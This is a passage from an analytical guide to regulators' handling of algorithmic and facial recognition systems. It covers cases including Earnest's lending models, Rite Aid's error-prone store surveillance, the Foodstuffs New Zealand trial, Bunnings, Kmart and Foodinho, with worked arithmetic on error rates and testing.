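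The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, where a rule that is neutral on its face leaves a protected group worse off. Until 2017, one model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest also allegedly failed to test individual inputs like this one, or the decisions of staff who could overrule the model. It then designed a second model at least partly to replicate decisions from the first loan product, so any bias in those decisions could have carried over.

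The state also alleged that Earnest ignored its own safeguards. Company policy required the compliance officer to receive a written certificate that each new lending criterion met the fair lending rules, but the officer never received one.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the college default rate. It must also:

- set up an oversight team with a named chair, and let staff report concerns about bias without repercussions;
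- test its models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff;
- keep an inventory of every model, with its training data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
- record each lending decision and keep the record for four years;
- review its compliance within 180 days, correct any failings, and report to the state, then report annually for three more years.

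The inventory would let an investigator work out which model rejected an applicant and whether anyone had tested it, but a requirement that the programme reflect "applicable guidance and best practices" is as vague as the order that failed in LabMD. The state alleged that Earnest's omissions were unfair "independently or in combination", so the case does not establish which tests would have been enough. The settlement also states that it does not approve Earnest's practices.

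### Do assessments become paper compliance?

The unused certificates illustrate a wider criticism. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argues that trainings, audits and paper trails are standing in for real protection. Waldman borrows the argument from Lauren Edelman's research on US discrimination law. The law did not define discrimination precisely, so companies' own staff decided what compliance meant and focused on avoiding lawsuits. They wrote policies, set up complaint procedures and appointed diversity officers. Judges at first mentioned these measures, later counted them as evidence, and eventually sometimes treated their existence alone as proof that a company had not discriminated.

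Waldman sees privacy law going the same way because its terms are vague and many of its duties are procedural. Companies often think of risk as risk to themselves, and an impact assessment gives such companies a convenient paper trail. A deputy general counsel told him that many privacy programmes were really about fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid describes a presentation that named only media attention and customer acceptance as risks of facial recognition.

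The strongest example in *Privacy Law's False Promise* is a 2012 report on Google's privacy programme, which Google had to commission under an FTC order. The outside assessor relied on Google's own answers to its questions to conclude that Google had a process for assessing privacy risks.

Waldman interviewed a small group of professionals, so his interviews cannot show how common the problem is. He accepts that many privacy staff are sincere and that the threat of a large fine helps them get executives to listen. A critic in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) called it "a false conclusion" that assessments do not work.

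In both the Snap and Earnest cases, the authority examined evidence beyond the document itself. The ICO refused to accept redacted copies of Snap's early assessments and demanded the internal reviews cited in them. It also read Snap's daily log of problems with My AI's answers and compared the assessment with the notice shown to users. Massachusetts drew on Earnest's internal chats, which it said showed concern about underwriters misapplying adjustments, and alleged that the compliance officer had never received a certificate.

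But both authorities had already opened an investigation. A company generally has to show its assessment to a regulator only if a high risk remains or the regulator asks for it. The company's own rating therefore decides whether anyone outside sees the assessment before launch, so the company has a reason to write "medium". When Snap's rating was disputed, the ICO relied on a statement from Snap's own executive, which is uncomfortably close to what Waldman criticised in the Google report.

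How far an authority investigates also depends on the law it is enforcing. Article 35 requires a risk assessment, so the ICO could close its case without testing My AI's answers, and its decision describes no such test. Massachusetts was enforcing laws against discrimination, so it had to look at which applicants were turned down. A well-written assessment would have been little help to Earnest if its models still treated Black applicants worse.

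### Specimen entries for a chatbot

Suppose an energy supplier plans to add a chatbot, built on another company's model, to its customer app. People will ask it about bills, debts and power cuts. The entries below use invented figures and rate likelihood as remote, possible or probable, before and after controls.

| Harm | Likelihood | Evidence | Control and status | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
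| A customer in debt gets wrong advice, misses a payment plan and loses their supply (severe) | Probable; remote after controls | Staff asked 600 questions from old calls and got 31 wrong answers, 9 of them about payment plans. With the control on, 1 of 200 debt questions went wrong. | The chatbot answers debt questions only from approved text and offers a human adviser. Implemented. | Head of customer service |
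| Someone without authority reads health details that a customer gave to explain late payment (significant) | Possible; remote once masking works | 70 of 500 old chats mentioned an illness. | A notice asks customers not to share health details. Implemented. Software masks such details before storage. Planned. | Head of engineering |
| A violent partner who shares the account reads the customer's conversations (severe) | Possible; remote after controls | One account in five has more than one user. | The app hides past chats until the customer enters a personal PIN. Implemented; testers on shared accounts could not open them. | Product manager |
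| Customers who write imperfect English get worse advice (significant) | Probable; possible after controls | On the same 300 questions, 4 percent of answers were wrong in standard English and 11 percent in learners' English. | The chatbot passes unclear questions to staff, who repeat the test after every model update. Partially implemented. | Head of customer service |
| The model's developer trains on customers' conversations (significant) | Possible; remote after controls | The developer's standard terms allow it. | The contract forbids it, and an engineer checks the account setting monthly. Implemented. | Procurement manager |

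The company could not approve this launch outright, because the masking software does not exist yet and the chatbot still serves some customers worse than others. The responsible official could approve it on condition that the masking works in a live test and the gap in wrong answers between customers falls below a figure the company sets in advance. The risk from a violent partner needs a written justification even after the rating drops to remote, because the harm could be very serious. The assessment should record the data protection officer's advice and what the company did about it, although the officer is not responsible for any of the entries.

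## Testing accuracy before and after launch

A company can only guess at the ratings in its risk assessment until it measures how often its system is wrong. The FTC (2023) sued Rite Aid in a federal court in Pennsylvania in December 2023, alleging that the pharmacy chain never measured the accuracy of the facial recognition it used to keep suspected shoplifters out of its stores.

Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge entered the settlement in February 2024. On 5 March, the FTC replaced an order that had bound the company since 2010 with a much longer one, according to the agency's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The complaint therefore shows what the FTC faulted and the new order shows what it required, but no court decided whether the allegations were true.

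### How the system worked

When it announced the settlement, the FTC said Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. Two vendors supplied the software, one after the other. Rite Aid built a watchlist of "persons of interest" from security camera stills, phone photographs and occasionally police or news pictures.

Cameras captured shoppers' faces, and the software scored how closely each one matched the faces on the watchlist. When a score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendor, employees received a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach the shopper, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

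The FTC alleged that Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and that its watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people. A long watchlist produces many wrong alerts even if the software is very accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A store with 1,000 visitors a day and a watchlist of 20,000 faces makes 20 million comparisons a day, so it can expect about 20 wrong alerts. If two people on the list also come in and the software catches both, 20 of the 22 alerts are false. With a watchlist of 500 local faces, the same software would raise about one false alert every two days.

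The FTC alleged that between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid's facial recognition system generated over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 alerts came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant place that one person could not plausibly have caused both. One enrolled face led to over 900 alerts in five days at more than 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, and in several cases employees asked shoppers to leave because of these alerts.

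Distance alone does not prove an alert wrong, since shoplifters can travel, but employees recorded thousands of false positives in the same eight months. The FTC gave no overall error rate because, by its account, Rite Aid had not kept the records needed to calculate one.

### Risks that nobody assessed

Rite Aid's presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only publicity and customer acceptance as risks. The FTC alleged that the company never considered how a false positive could harm shoppers, such as by preventing them from buying medicine or getting them arrested. It argued that Rite Aid could have foreseen these harms because the company had told employees to call the police.

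The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid ignored the risk of harming some groups more than others, a risk that came partly from its choice of stores. About 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Rite Aid had prioritized what it called "urban" areas and stores on public transport routes. Even software that worked equally well on everyone would have exposed more Black, Asian and Latino shoppers to a false accusation.

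The other was the software itself. Many facial recognition systems produce more false positives for Black and Asian people than for White people, and more errors for women than for men. At Rite Aid, low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in mainly Black or Asian areas and for people on the list with typically female names. In one incident, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake.

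The FTC inferred unequal accuracy from scores, neighbourhoods and first names, because nobody at Rite Aid had compared error rates by race or sex. That comparison could have confirmed or rebutted the suspicion.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Rite Aid to write a "System Assessment" before it uses any automated biometric system on customers for security, and again at least every 12 months. "Biometric" covers voices, fingerprints and ways of walking as well as faces. The assessment resembles the GDPR's impact assessment but asks for much more about accuracy. It has to review, among other things:

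- what employees or the police are likely to do to someone because of a wrong output;
- any tests of the error rate, and whether the testers used reliable methods and realistic conditions;
- how far the data used to train the algorithm resembles the customers it will analyse;
- the cameras and other devices, and how they affect errors;
- the locations of the stores and the make-up of the surrounding population;
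- whether customers can avoid the system without losing access to the store.

At least once a year, Rite Aid must give its board of directors the assessment, the rest of the monitoring programme and any evaluations of the programme. Directors who have received the assessment can no longer claim they thought publicity was the only risk.

### Testing before launch

The contract with Rite Aid's original vendor disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and any responsibility for false identifications. Some of the alerts included a similar disclaimer that placed the "entire risk" on the user. According to the FTC, Rite Aid never asked this vendor whether anyone had tested the product. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not count the false positives before expanding to more.

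By the time Rite Aid changed vendors, it allegedly knew or should have known that false positives were common, but it again asked for no test results. The new vendor's alerts included the words "PROBABLE match" and a recommendation to use discretion.

A vendor's disclaimer settles who pays in a dispute between the vendor and its customer. It did not protect Rite Aid from the FTC, which quoted the disclaimers as a sign that the company had been warned. A deployer that signs one should assume that nobody else will test the system. A vendor's more confident claims don't replace testing either. The FTC later charged IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, with making accuracy claims it could not support.

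The Rite Aid order requires documented tests before launch and at least once every 12 months afterwards. The tests must "materially replicate" the conditions of actual use, including how the system captures images and what employees do. Rite Aid also has to check the system's results against independent evidence, such as a government identity document that confirms the name of a person the software identified. Both missed matches and false matches count as errors.

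For a chain of stores, such a test might enrol 200 volunteers on a watchlist, using the same cameras and phones staff would use. These volunteers and 200 others who are not on the list would walk through a working store at different times of day. Employees would receive the alerts and decide what to do, and the testers would compare those decisions with the volunteers' identity documents. The watchlist should also include enough other faces to make it as long as the real one, because a system that makes few mistakes with 200 faces may make many with 20,000.

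The order limits how realistic tests can be because it allows testing only on people who have given express consent. Volunteers who know about the cameras are likely to behave differently from a shoplifter wearing a hood, so accuracy may be higher in tests than in daily use. This is a good reason to keep measuring it after launch.

### Error rates by group

The tests must also measure any statistically significant difference in error rates by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age or disability, alone or in combination. Under this wording, a company that tests few people can truthfully report that it found no significant difference, even if a larger test would find one. For example, if a company tests 50 people in each of two groups and finds two errors in one and four in the other, the difference is not statistically significant. With the same error rates among 2,000 people in each group, it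 is. Readers of a company's test report should therefore check the sample sizes.

The current FTC may care less about these comparisons. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) describes Rite Aid as the agency's first action to treat discriminatory use of AI as an unfair practice. On 7 August 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring claims based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination". Chairman Ferguson said the agency never had the authority to impose liability for disparate impact, according to Compliance Alliance's *FTC Ditches 'Disparate Impact'* (2026). American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that both commissioners voted for the policy, which is not binding, and that the agency also reviewed its past settlements of this kind.

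Most of the Rite Aid complaint does not depend on that theory. The facial recognition charge was that Rite Aid failed to take reasonable steps to prevent false positives, and a shopper whom staff wrongly throw out suffers the same injury whatever her race. Deployers also have other authorities to consider, such as Massachusetts, which made Earnest test its lending models for disparate impact. Even if the FTC never asks, a company will want to know its system's error rate for each group, because a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time overall may be wrong 15 percent of the time for one group.

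### Image standards that nobody enforced

Rite Aid knew that poor photos cause false positives. Its vendor had warned that without good photos "an enrollment is not useful", and company policy required photos with even lighting, a neutral expression, no glasses and both ears visible.

The FTC alleged that employees regularly ignored these rules. They enrolled people who were wearing hats or looking away, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video monitor. One employee told the vendor that most of the cameras' images were inadequate, partly because many thefts happened at night, when the pictures were worst. An executive complained that one picture, which carried an instruction to contact the police, had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day it was uploaded.

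Rite Aid's policy was unrealistic because cameras seldom capture portrait-quality images of people stealing. Applying it strictly would have required the company to discard much of its watchlist or buy better cameras. Either would have been better than keeping a written standard without enforcing it, which mainly showed that Rite Aid understood the problem.

Under the order, Rite Aid must enforce written standards for image quality and have a reasonable basis for enrolling each person. It must review the watchlist at least once a month and remove any image that falls below the standards or has produced two or more wrong outputs. It must also set a deletion date for each kind of biometric data, normally no more than five years away. Rite Aid had allegedly kept images indefinitely.

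The two-error rule is blunt because it requires removing an image that has led to 500 correct alerts and two wrong ones. But a judge could easily tell whether Rite Aid had obeyed it, which was not true of the order in LabMD to be "reasonable".

The rule could have prevented alerts from a picture that Rite Aid employees in the Bronx uploaded on 16 May 2020. By July the picture had generated over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 percent of all the alerts in the chain. More than 99 percent of the picture's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of them, and every recorded outcome was a "Bad Match". Under the order, Rite Aid would have had to remove the picture at its next monthly review if employees had recorded at least two of the errors.

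### Training

Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but the FTC alleged that in nearly all cases Rite Aid had no record that anyone had received it. The training materials covered how to use the app and enrol people, but they mentioned false positives briefly or not at all and did not cover how to compare two faces.

Rite Aid had no other check on the accuracy of an alert. Employees were supposed to call out the name on the watchlist before asking someone to leave, but most entries had no name, and the company did not require employees to look at identification. Untrained employees also decided which alerts to record as bad matches, so even the few records Rite Aid kept depended on their ability to compare faces.

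The order requires training at least once a year for everyone who operates or oversees a system. The training must cover how to judge whether an output is wrong, which images are good enough to use, the system's known limits, and human biases such as the tendency to trust a machine's answer.

### Monitoring, and what unresolved alerts hide

Rite Aid's original software had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The replacement had one, and company policy required employees to "resolve" every alert by entering the outcome. Employees allegedly left about two thirds of alerts unresolved between December 2019 and July 2020.

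This gap makes any error rate almost meaningless. Suppose that employees resolve one third of all alerts and mark 20 percent of those as wrong. A manager might report an error rate of 20 percent. But nobody knows anything about the other two thirds:

- If every unresolved alert was right, the wrong share is 1/3 × 20 percent, or about 7 percent of all alerts.
- If every unresolved alert was wrong, it is 7 percent plus the unresolved 67 percent, or about 73 percent.

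The true figure could lie anywhere between 7 and 73 percent. The width of this range equals the share of alerts left unresolved, so collecting more alerts narrows it only if employees resolve a larger share. If they resolved 95 percent and again marked 20 percent of those as wrong, the range would shrink to between 19 and 24 percent.

There is little reason to assume that the unresolved alerts resemble the resolved ones. Employees may skip the paperwork when an alert is obviously wrong, which would make the system look more accurate than it is. Or they may record an outcome only after a confrontation that went badly, which would make it look less accurate.

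A company that already has such a backlog can check a random sample. Suppose employees resolved 3,000 of 9,000 alerts and marked 600 as wrong. Trained reviewers then examine 300 of the remaining 6,000 at random and find that 120, or 40 percent, were wrong. The company can estimate that about 2,400 of the unresolved alerts were wrong, which brings the total to 3,000 of 9,000, or one third, give or take about four percentage points. Without those few days of work, it would know only that between 7 and 73 percent of all the alerts were wrong. This method works only if the company has kept the live images and the reviewers are good at comparing faces.

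Software can flag some errors without a human reviewer, such as alerts for the same person in New York and California on the same day, or a single database entry that sets off alerts in dozens of stores. The FTC found these patterns in alert records, so Rite Aid could presumably have found them while the system was running.

The order requires Rite Aid to record, for every output, whether the company determined that the output was wrong and what employees did in response. At least once a year, the company must review those actions, update the training, and stop letting anyone who increases the risk to customers operate the system.

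Customers are the other source of information about errors. Rite Aid had allegedly told employees not to reveal the technology to them, so a shopper wrongly accused of theft had little chance of knowing why. Under the order, the company must post notices about the system and write to anyone it adds to a watchlist or takes harmful action against, unless safety prevents this. It must confirm a customer's complaint in writing within seven days. Within 30 days after that, it must tell the customer in writing whether the output was wrong and how it reached that view. Errors found this way count towards the two after which Rite Aid must remove an image.

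### The rule to stop

The order forbids Rite Aid to launch a biometric security system, or to keep running one, in either of two situations.

The FTC can fault a company simply for lacking evidence that its system is accurate. Its order requires Rite Aid to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the outputs are likely to be accurate, which means objective tests by qualified people using methods that their profession accepts. The burden of proof therefore falls on the company. By the FTC's account, Rite Aid had kept its system on for years although it had no reasonable basis to believe any given alert.

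Even when evidence exists, Rite Aid must also stop using the system if the company has reason to believe that wrong outputs risk causing substantial injury, discrimination, stigma or severe distress, and if changes to the programme do not substantially remove the risk in time. Customer complaints and the company's own tests both count as reasons.

Neither part sets a numerical limit. A system whose alerts are right 60 percent of the time is arguably "likely to be accurate", yet if employees act on every alert, they will eject four innocent people for every six suspects. The system should then fail on the risk of injury, but a company eager to keep it could argue that its changes had reduced the risk enough. The wording is therefore weakest when a company has the most to lose by stopping. A careful deployer would set its own limit before launch, such as a maximum share of wrong alerts, and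 name the person who must switch the system off if the share goes above that limit.

The order also does not require an independent assessment of Rite Aid's biometric testing, which the company may carry out and judge itself. The FTC can demand the records, but it would have to ask for them. For information security, the order requires independent assessors and forbids them to rely mainly on what managers tell them. Reliance on managers was the weakness Waldman found in the report on Google.

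Based on the case, the FTC advised other businesses that they need to test, assess and monitor such systems and make sure they perform properly "in real-world settings". This guidance is not binding, and the detailed terms bind only Rite Aid.

### The breaches of the 2010 order

The other charge against Rite Aid concerned data security, not facial recognition. In 2010 the company had settled FTC charges over its protection of personal information, agreeing to run a security programme, choose service providers carefully, require safeguards in their contracts, and document all of this.

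The FTC alleged that from 2017 Rite Aid gave personal information to over 420 outside companies and often vetted them only by phone or in meetings. Staff had a form with eight standard questions for these conversations but frequently left most answers blank. Rite Aid also often obtained no supporting documents from these vendors, including some it considered high risk. Many contracts had few or no security requirements. Two outside assessors, PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2020 and Protiviti in 2022, told the company about some of these failings.

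The 2010 order called for "reasonable steps", much like the order that the appeals court struck down in LabMD. The FTC dealt with the vagueness by comparing Rite Aid's conduct with Rite Aid's own policies, which required written answers from vendors and periodic reassessments. It did something similar with the image standards. Because the company settled, no judge ruled on this approach. The case suggests that a company can be worse off with an ambitious policy nobody follows than with a modest one that staff follow.

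Violating an FTC order can bring heavy penalties, but in the Rite Aid case the agency asked the court for an injunction and did not name a sum. The company had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier.

### Rite Aid's denial and the critics

Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, it said it had piloted the technology in a limited number of stores and stopped more than three years earlier, before the FTC began to investigate.

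The FTC's and Rite Aid's accounts of the system's scale differ less than they seem to. The FTC alleged that 130 stores were a majority of those using the technology, so there were fewer than 260. Rite Aid still had about 2,100 stores in 2023, so it could fairly call that a limited number. Its word "pilot" is harder to accept, because the system allegedly ran for at least seven years and grew after an initial trial. Both sides agree that Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, but the FTC alleged that it did so only after learning that the press was about to report on it. The company's statement did not address the error figures.

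Some critics thought the order did too little. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that Rite Aid's conduct would have been wrong even if the software had been perfectly accurate, because scanning everyone who walks in treats them all as suspects. EFF wants laws that require opt-in consent. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future wants an outright ban on face surveillance by companies and governments (*FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition*, 2023). Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center supported the action but pointed out that the FTC can only proceed case by case (*FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice*, 2023).

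EFF is right that once the ban ends, Rite Aid could lawfully scan every shopper without asking, as long as it posted notices and the system passed its tests. Accuracy tests can show whether a company accuses the wrong people, but not whether it should be searching everyone's face at all.

Hot Air's opinion piece *FTC Bans Rite Aid AI Facial Recognition to Fight Shoplifting* (2023) objected that the ban deprived retailers of a defence against theft that the police were failing to prevent. It suggested that the worst outcome was a request for identification, for which an apology should suffice. It also assumed that Rite Aid was using a newer and better system, although the company said it had stopped.

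The allegations describe much worse treatment than a request for identification. Employees allegedly searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the child was so distraught. But the critics have a point about benefits, which the unfairness test weighs against the harm. The complaint contains only a bare assertion about them, with no estimate of how many thefts the system prevented or how many alerts were correct.

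I think the FTC would still have had the better argument, for a reason Hot Air missed. The FTC charged Rite Aid with using the technology without reasonable precautions, so the harm should be weighed against whatever Rite Aid gained by skipping the tests, which can't have been much.

Biometric Update, a trade publication, made the more practical objection that some of the order's requirements would probably become moot as the technology and the rules changed. That objection seems stronger against the five-year ban than against the testing terms, which don't specify a technology and would also apply to a better system.

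### Whether anyone used the programme

The order bans facial recognition in Rite Aid's stores and on its websites until March 2029. Before then, the monitoring programme could apply only to other biometric security systems, such as voice recognition, and there is no public sign that Rite Aid used such a system on its customers.

Rite Aid did not last that long. It left bankruptcy in September 2024 with some shelves still bare (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) and filed again in May 2025, two months after its first annual compliance report to the FTC was due. Bacon (2025) reported in October that the last 89 stores had closed.

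The most detailed testing requirements in the FTC's facial recognition cases have therefore probably never applied to a working system. Nobody has learned from them what the tests cost, how many false positives they catch, or whether enough shoppers would volunteer. A retailer that copies the requirements will have to find this out for itself, preferably by trying them in one store first.

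## Controlling what staff do with the system's output

Even a well-tested system makes mistakes, and whether they hurt anyone depends on what staff do next. At Rite Aid, untrained employees acted on alerts and left most of them unresolved. A supermarket group in New Zealand ran a similar system under stricter rules, and the country's Privacy Commissioner credited those rules when he found the group's trial lawful. Elsewhere, authorities have faulted companies whose staff had little preparation, acted on suspicion or played no part in the decision.

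### The supermarkets that passed

Foodstuffs North Island, which franchises more than 300 supermarkets, trialled live facial recognition in 25 of them from 8 February to 7 September 2024 to identify people who had already been violent or done other serious harm there. Privacy Commissioner Michael Webster had recommended the trial and monitored it. In June 2025 he found that scanning every visitor was highly intrusive, but that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level and the trial complied with the Privacy Act.

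According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* and the law firm Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*, the main safeguards were:

- an alert only when the software scored two faces as at least 90 percent alike, a threshold that Foodstuffs raised to 92.5 percent during the trial;
- a check of every alert by two trained employees before anyone responded;
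- a watchlist limited to seriously harmful behaviour, especially violence, with no one under 18 and no one whom staff thought vulnerable;
- a separate watchlist for each store, with entries kept for two years;
- deletion of unmatched faces within a minute, and of matched faces by midnight if staff took no action.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the cameras made 225,972,004 scans, counting repeat visits, and that the software raised 1,742 alerts. Staff judged 1,208 of the alerts (69.3 percent) to be correct and the other 534 to be wrong or too doubtful to confirm.

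The 92.5 percent threshold sets how alike two faces must look to the software before it sends an alert. It is not an accuracy rate, because the share of correct alerts also depends on how many innocent people walk past the camera. Foodstuffs blurs this distinction in its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which describes the current setting as "an accuracy level of 93%". An employee who takes that phrase literally will expect about one false alert in 14, but staff in the trial failed to confirm nearly one alert in three.

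### Errors that got past the staff

RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that staff approached the wrong person nine times during the trial and asked two of those people to leave. RNZ attributes all nine cases to human error. That is true only in a narrow sense, because each time the software had already made a mistake that the two checks existed to catch.

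The real number may be higher. Sagen reviewed the full inquiry report in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a New Zealand civil liberties group, and estimated that in up to 13 alerts, staff approached someone without the double check or realised afterwards that they had the wrong person. For another 104 alerts, the stores' notes were unclear or incomplete. In 31 of these, staff had definitely approached someone but had not recorded whether the person matched.

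Sagen adds the two figures together and counts 117 failures out of 1,736 alerts, a slightly lower total than the Commissioner's. This overstates the evidence, since a missing note doesn't show that someone was wrongly accused, though it doesn't rule that out either. The checks failed in about 0.7 percent of alerts if all 104 unclear cases were handled correctly, and in 6.7 percent if none were. The Commissioner recommended better records for this reason.

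Sagen also reports that Foodstuffs should have looked for poor watchlist images before the trial began, and that this failure contributed to one serious misidentification. Foodstuffs responded to the early mistakes by raising the threshold. According to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, it also tightened image quality, the rules for checking alerts and staff training, and no further harmful incidents occurred afterwards. The Commissioner counted this willingness to fix the system during the trial among the safeguards.

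### The effect on crime, and the improvements still demanded

Scarlatti, an analytics firm, evaluated the trial for Foodstuffs and estimated that the technology reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16 percent, or about 115 incidents. In its 2026 assessment, Foodstuffs estimated a 13 percent reduction over the whole period to July 2026, with about 369 serious incidents avoided.

These estimates come from a weaker comparison than Scarlatti had planned. It meant to compare the trial stores with stores that lacked the technology, but according to Sagen the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators relied more on how results changed over time. Foodstuffs also paid for the evaluation. The Commissioner accepted that the trial had reduced serious violence but advised "a degree of caution" about the results. Scarlatti thought the technology had most likely made false approaches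 more common, so the case for it depends on whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

Webster cleared only the trial, with the safeguards it had. Before Foodstuffs made the system permanent or added stores, he wanted it to:

- bring its written procedures and system settings into line with what staff actually did;
- keep checking whether the system was still justified by its effect on serious offending;
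- measure whether skin tone affected the software's accuracy or the way staff responded;
- consider whether 92.5 percent was high enough;
- keep lesser offences, such as ordinary shoplifting, off the watchlist.

The request about skin tone matters because the developer had not trained the software on New Zealand's population. Webster could not be sure that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, so he made human checks a condition of using it. But employees can share the software's bias or add their own, so he also asked Foodstuffs to measure their responses.

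The 2026 assessment shows how Foodstuffs responded to some of this advice. The threshold is now 93 percent. Two authorised employees must check each new watchlist entry and each alert, and staff act on a match only if both confirm it. The system records the checkers' names. Staff get access only after finishing their training, and Foodstuffs reviews the watchlists every quarter for poor images, excessive false positives and signs of bias.

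One privacy safeguard makes the staff's checks harder to audit. The system deletes the shopper's image at midnight, and the alert log, which Foodstuffs keeps for three years, contains no images. An auditor can therefore see who confirmed a match but cannot compare the two faces to judge whether that person was right. A company in this position could have a third trained employee recheck a random sample of alerts before midnight and log only the verdict. That would measure how well staff compare faces without keeping the images any longer.

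Foodstuffs had an advantage most deployers lack, since the Commissioner's office commented on its safeguards before judging them. Sagen sees a risk of bias in this. A company planning a similar deployment should still ask its regulator for comments in advance, because they are the closest thing to a standard it will get.

### Bunnings: staff checks without the paperwork

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, ran facial recognition in 63 stores between November 2018 and November 2021, according to the *Bunnings determination* by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The system compared every visitor's face with a database of people Bunnings considered a risk. Mallesons' *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* explains that the system deleted unmatched faces within about four milliseconds and sent alerts to a small group of employees.

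Australian law treats such scans as sensitive information, which companies may collect only with consent or under an exemption. In November 2024 Kind found that Bunnings had no consent and did not qualify for an exemption because scanning everyone was out of proportion to the problem. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists her other findings: unclear and sometimes missing signs, no clear policy on handling the data, and too little staff training.

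In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the main finding and upheld the rest. It agreed with Kind that the questions were whether facial recognition was a suitable and effective response to repeat offenders, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether its use was proportionate. But it decided that Bunnings' use was necessary and proportionate. According to Kind's summary in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, the Tribunal's reasons were that Bunnings faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders in large stores, that many of its products can be used as weapons, and that it kept little data and protected it well.

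Bunnings lost on notice and governance. According to the OAIC, the tribunal held that the company's posters had not properly informed customers and that it should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. According to Dowdle's *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia*, Bunnings had taken legal advice, given managers one presentation and trained six employees, but this was not enough.

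InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) reports that the tribunal also found that the technology sometimes produced false positives, which staff reviewed and discarded. Bunnings seems to have had working human checks, but they did not excuse the missing assessment. A deployer has to be able to prove both that its staff catch mistakes and that it considered possible mistakes beforehand.

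Kind did not appeal. She told retailers to treat the ruling as a "useful case study, rather than a green light", and the OAIC has since updated its guidance. Bunnings plans to bring facial recognition back from early 2027, starting in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*.

### Kmart: when human judgement is the problem

Between June 2020 and July 2022, Kmart Australia scanned the faces of everyone who entered 28 of its stores or came to the returns desk, to stop refund fraud (Maddocks, *Key learnings from the OAIC's recent determination*, 2025). Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind found in August 2025 that Kmart had breached the Privacy Act.

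The main issue was necessity. Kind accepted that the system might have been effective and convenient, but held that this alone could not justify collecting sensitive information about every visitor (quoted in iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy*). Refund fraud is also a weaker justification than violence, because a dishonest customer has to ask for money at a counter, where staff can check a receipt or an identity document without scanning everyone else.

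Kmart's owner, Wesfarmers, replied that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85 percent between August 2024 and March 2025, while other threatening incidents rose by 28 percent. The comparison is suggestive, but Kmart had switched the system off two years before that period began, so something else may well have caused the rise.

Kmart's employees also decided whom to watch. They could mark a customer who seemed suspicious, and the system then flagged that customer as "known" on every later visit, according to the law firm KHQ. Kind noted that staff were acting on subjective opinions, not detecting fraud. Having the same staff confirm the alerts would not have helped, because an alert could correctly identify a customer who had done nothing wrong. Foodstuffs checks staff judgment by asking for supporting evidence of a listed kind of behaviour before adding anyone to its watchlist.

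The Kmart decision is weaker evidence than the Bunnings ruling. The same tribunal is reviewing it, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. If the tribunal follows its reasoning in Bunnings, the outcome will probably depend on how serious it thinks refund fraud is and what else Kmart could have done.

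### Foodinho: couriers with nobody to appeal to

In the shops, employees acted on the system's alerts, but some systems act on people directly. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. It allows exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let people reach a person, give their side and contest the decision.

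Foodinho delivers food in Italy for the Glovo group, and its algorithms rated couriers and could exclude them from work. In 2021 Italy's Garante fined it €2.6 million. GRC World Forums reports that Foodinho had no procedure for couriers to obtain human intervention or contest a decision, and that it had not made sure its ratings were accurate and fair. The Garante ordered Foodinho to correct both failures. JD Supra reports that in a parallel case the Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and told the company to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct.

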